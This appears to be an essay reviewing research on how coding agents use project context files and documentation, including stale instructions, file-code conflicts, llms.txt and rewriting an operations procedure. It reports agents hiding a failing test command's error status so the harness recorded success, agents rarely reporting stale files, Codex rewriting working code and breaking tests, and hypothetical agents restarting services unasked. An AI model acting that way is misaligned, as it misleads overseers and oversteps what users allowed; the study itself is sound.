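Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on 356 projects and found that 23.0% had outdated references to code in their context files. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in README files, which are written for people.

These figures are more consistent than they look. Ghimire and Damian's projects had about 12 such mentions each. If each mention has an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a project is 1 − 0.978¹² ≈ 0.23. The match is partly luck, since the two studies counted different things, but the calculation shows how files that are mostly accurate can still mislead agents in many projects.

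Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested what one wrong line does. They took three outdated lines from real context files and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs in the same projects. In some runs the line stayed as it was, in others they corrected it, and in others they removed it. The table shows how many runs used the old location:

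| What the line gave | Line left outdated | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The outdated file location did no harm because none of the bugs required that file. But every fix needed testing, so nearly every agent ran the outdated command. The command named a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents also shortened the command's output in a way that hid its error status, so the harness recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the fix ran no tests.

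The agents still fixed almost every bug, so a maintainer looking only at the results would not have noticed a problem. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Removing the line did not reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference.

Agents used an old location in 133 runs. In 21 of those runs they mentioned the problem in their final message, but they never corrected the file or suggested correcting it. The prompt was only a bug report, so leaving the file alone was reasonable, but saying nothing meant the next session would run into the same error. A team could add a line such as "If anything in this file turns out to be wrong, tell me in your final message."

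### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for status messages to use Python's print command while the code used Python's logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file.

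Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of its 80 runs, but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. No people did these tasks. A new employee might also have followed the file, since nothing in it shows whether the file or the code is out of date, but would probably have asked before rewriting working code.

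As a remedy, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each conflict. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting.

This worked so well partly because the file, not the code, was outdated in every project. In real projects, the team may want to change the code instead. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. At least 33 were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. One of their example rules bans the library moment because the team is replacing it. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence could see moment throughout the old code and keep using it. The team could prevent this by writing "We are replacing moment,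 so don't use it in new code, and leave the old uses alone."

Rearranging an instruction file may not help agents follow it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the file's size, the number of files, the position of an instruction, and whether another instruction contradicted it. According to Ghimire and Damian's summary, the file's structure made no difference to how well agents followed instructions, but agents followed them less well as the session went on.

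### When part of a page is missing

In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) deleted parts of the reference pages for four less common Python libraries and had models that are now old complete code with what remained. Removing the written description made little difference. Removing the example cut the success rate of the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, from 66–82% to 22–39%, depending on the library.

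This is weaker evidence than it seems that models need examples but not explanations. The researchers had made each test question from the example on the page, so deleting the example also deleted the answer. In another test, where the example didn't match the question, four of the five models did better without it. With the example present, the models had often copied its pattern even though the task was different. Several varied examples should therefore be safer than one, since a single example can mislead a model as it can a student.

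### The llms.txt proposal

*The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024; last revised August 2026) proposes that websites publish a short index for language models. The file begins with the name of the site or project, usually followed by a summary, and then lists links with brief notes. An agent is supposed to read the index and fetch only the pages it needs, preferably as plain text without menus and advertisements.

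Thousands of sites have published an llms.txt file, including the developer documentation sites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This shows that website owners hope agents will use the file, but evidence that agents do is harder to find. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption stalls as major AI platforms ignore proposed standard* reported that the big AI companies' systems ignored it through 2025. A later study of server logs, discussed by the web agency Something Inc., had more mixed results. Meta's crawler fetched llms.txt 193 times, more often than it fetched robots.txt, which sets the rules for crawlers. The other three crawlers each behaved differently, and at least one ignored llms.txt. According to specification.website's *llms.txt*, no model developer discloses whether its crawlers read the file.

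Crawler logs don't really test Howard's idea, though, because crawlers collect pages in bulk, while Howard wants an agent to consult the index when it is helping someone. To do that, the agent has to know the index exists. *Agent-Friendly Documentation Spec* (Carey, 2026) lists agents' ignorance of llms.txt as a common problem and opens with a line telling them where its index is. *How to Make Your Docs Agent-Ready* (Datta, 2026) adds a warning from the software company Prisma that a harness may cut off a long index without the agent noticing.

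A direct test would be to ask an agent the same questions about a product with and without the llms.txt index and count the correct answers each time. Howard recommends that site owners do the first half of this test by asking an agent questions with only llms.txt as a starting point.

### Whether agents need documentation of their own

Companies that sell documentation software disagree publicly about whether writing for AI agents requires a different approach from writing for people. ReadMe's *Writing Documentation That Works for Both Humans and Language Models* (2026) opens with the claim that "There is no separate style for AI-friendly docs." On this view, a clear page is clear to everyone, and models only make the problems caused by an unclear page easier to see. Lian (2026), writing for ReadMe's competitor Fern, argues in *Write LLM-friendly docs in March 2026* that docs can work for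 people without working for agents.

Lian and ReadMe mostly discuss different things. Lian mainly complains that web pages contain a lot of formatting code, which uses up the limited amount of text a model can read. ReadMe discusses the wording, and even there it acknowledges some differences between agents and human readers. It recommends stating units, because models often can't infer them, and repeating required information on every page, because agents often don't follow links. Someone reading a whole manual would find that repetition tedious.

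Mintlify's *How agents read your docs*, from another vendor, makes a more specific claim about inference. If a manual uses both "workspace" and "organization" for the same thing, most people will work that out, but an agent may treat them as two things. The table separates such opinions from claims that somebody has tested:

| Claim | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People cope with inconsistent terms better than agents do | Mintlify | Vendor's opinion |
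| Agents often don't follow links to required information | ReadMe | Vendor's opinion |
| Agents gain little from an overview of the project | Gloaguen and colleagues | Tested on 438 tasks |
| Agents benefit from a warning about slow tests | Khatri | Tested on five tasks, with one of two agents |
| Models need examples more than descriptions | Chen and colleagues | Tested, but the examples contained the answers |

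The finding about overviews is the best evidence that agents can do without something people need. Bransford and Johnson's listeners remembered about twice as much when they knew the topic in advance. But an agent can list every folder in a project almost instantly, so an overview mostly repeats what it can easily find. Listing folders doesn't show it why a rule exists or when a restart is safe. Cutting the overview from a context file is reasonable, but the finding doesn't justify cutting the reasons as well.

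None of these experiments gave the same page to people and to agents, so they can't show that agents need more explicit conditions than people do. The practical dispute may also matter less than it seems, because a team can write each fact once and have software produce both a web page and a plain-text version, as NVIDIA's *Engineer agentic documentation* recommends. This solves the formatting problem, but someone still has to decide how much the text should spell out.

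### Rewriting "restart the service if needed"

Suppose a shop's manual contains this procedure:

> 1. Set the payment timeout to 30 seconds.
> 2. Restart the service if needed.
> 3. Check that everything works.

An experienced operator knows that "the service" is the checkout and that it sometimes keeps its old settings until it restarts. They make the change, see that the old timeout still applies, and wait for a quiet moment to restart it. A new employee might look at the shop's home page, find it working, and conclude that no restart is needed, which would leave the old timeout in force.

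An agent could make the new employee's mistake. It could also restart the checkout at the busiest time of day, or restart the database too, to be safe. If "everything works" were false for an unrelated reason, it might keep restarting things. A more careful agent would look through the project for how the checkout loads its settings, and ask before interrupting customers. Step 2 does not make the careful course more likely than the others.

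Here is a version that supplies the condition, the target, the expected result and a place to stop:

> 1. On the live shop server, set `payment_timeout` to 30 in `checkout.conf`.
> 2. Run `checkout status`. If it shows a timeout of 30, you have finished.
> 3. If it shows any other value, ask the on-call engineer for permission to restart `checkout`. Customers can't pay during a restart.
> 4. Restart `checkout` once on the live shop server, and leave every other service running.
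> 5. Run `checkout status` again after one minute. It should show "running" and a timeout of 30.
> 6. If it doesn't, stop and send the output to the on-call engineer. Don't restart again.

Step 4 repeats the server's name in case a search returns only the second half of the page. This version helps the new employee as much as it helps the agent, since both lacked the same facts.

The rewrite has 90 words where the original had 16. An operator who changes timeouts every week has to read past five steps they already know, and may start skipping, as Carroll's learners did. The rewrite also contains more details that can go out of date, including a file name, a command and a server name. If somebody renames `checkout.conf`, only the rewrite will be wrong.

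The team can save experienced readers time by putting a summary above the steps: "Restart `checkout` only if its status still shows the old timeout." This sentence gives the condition and the target in 11 words. If the team has time for only one change, it should replace step 2 of the original with this sentence.
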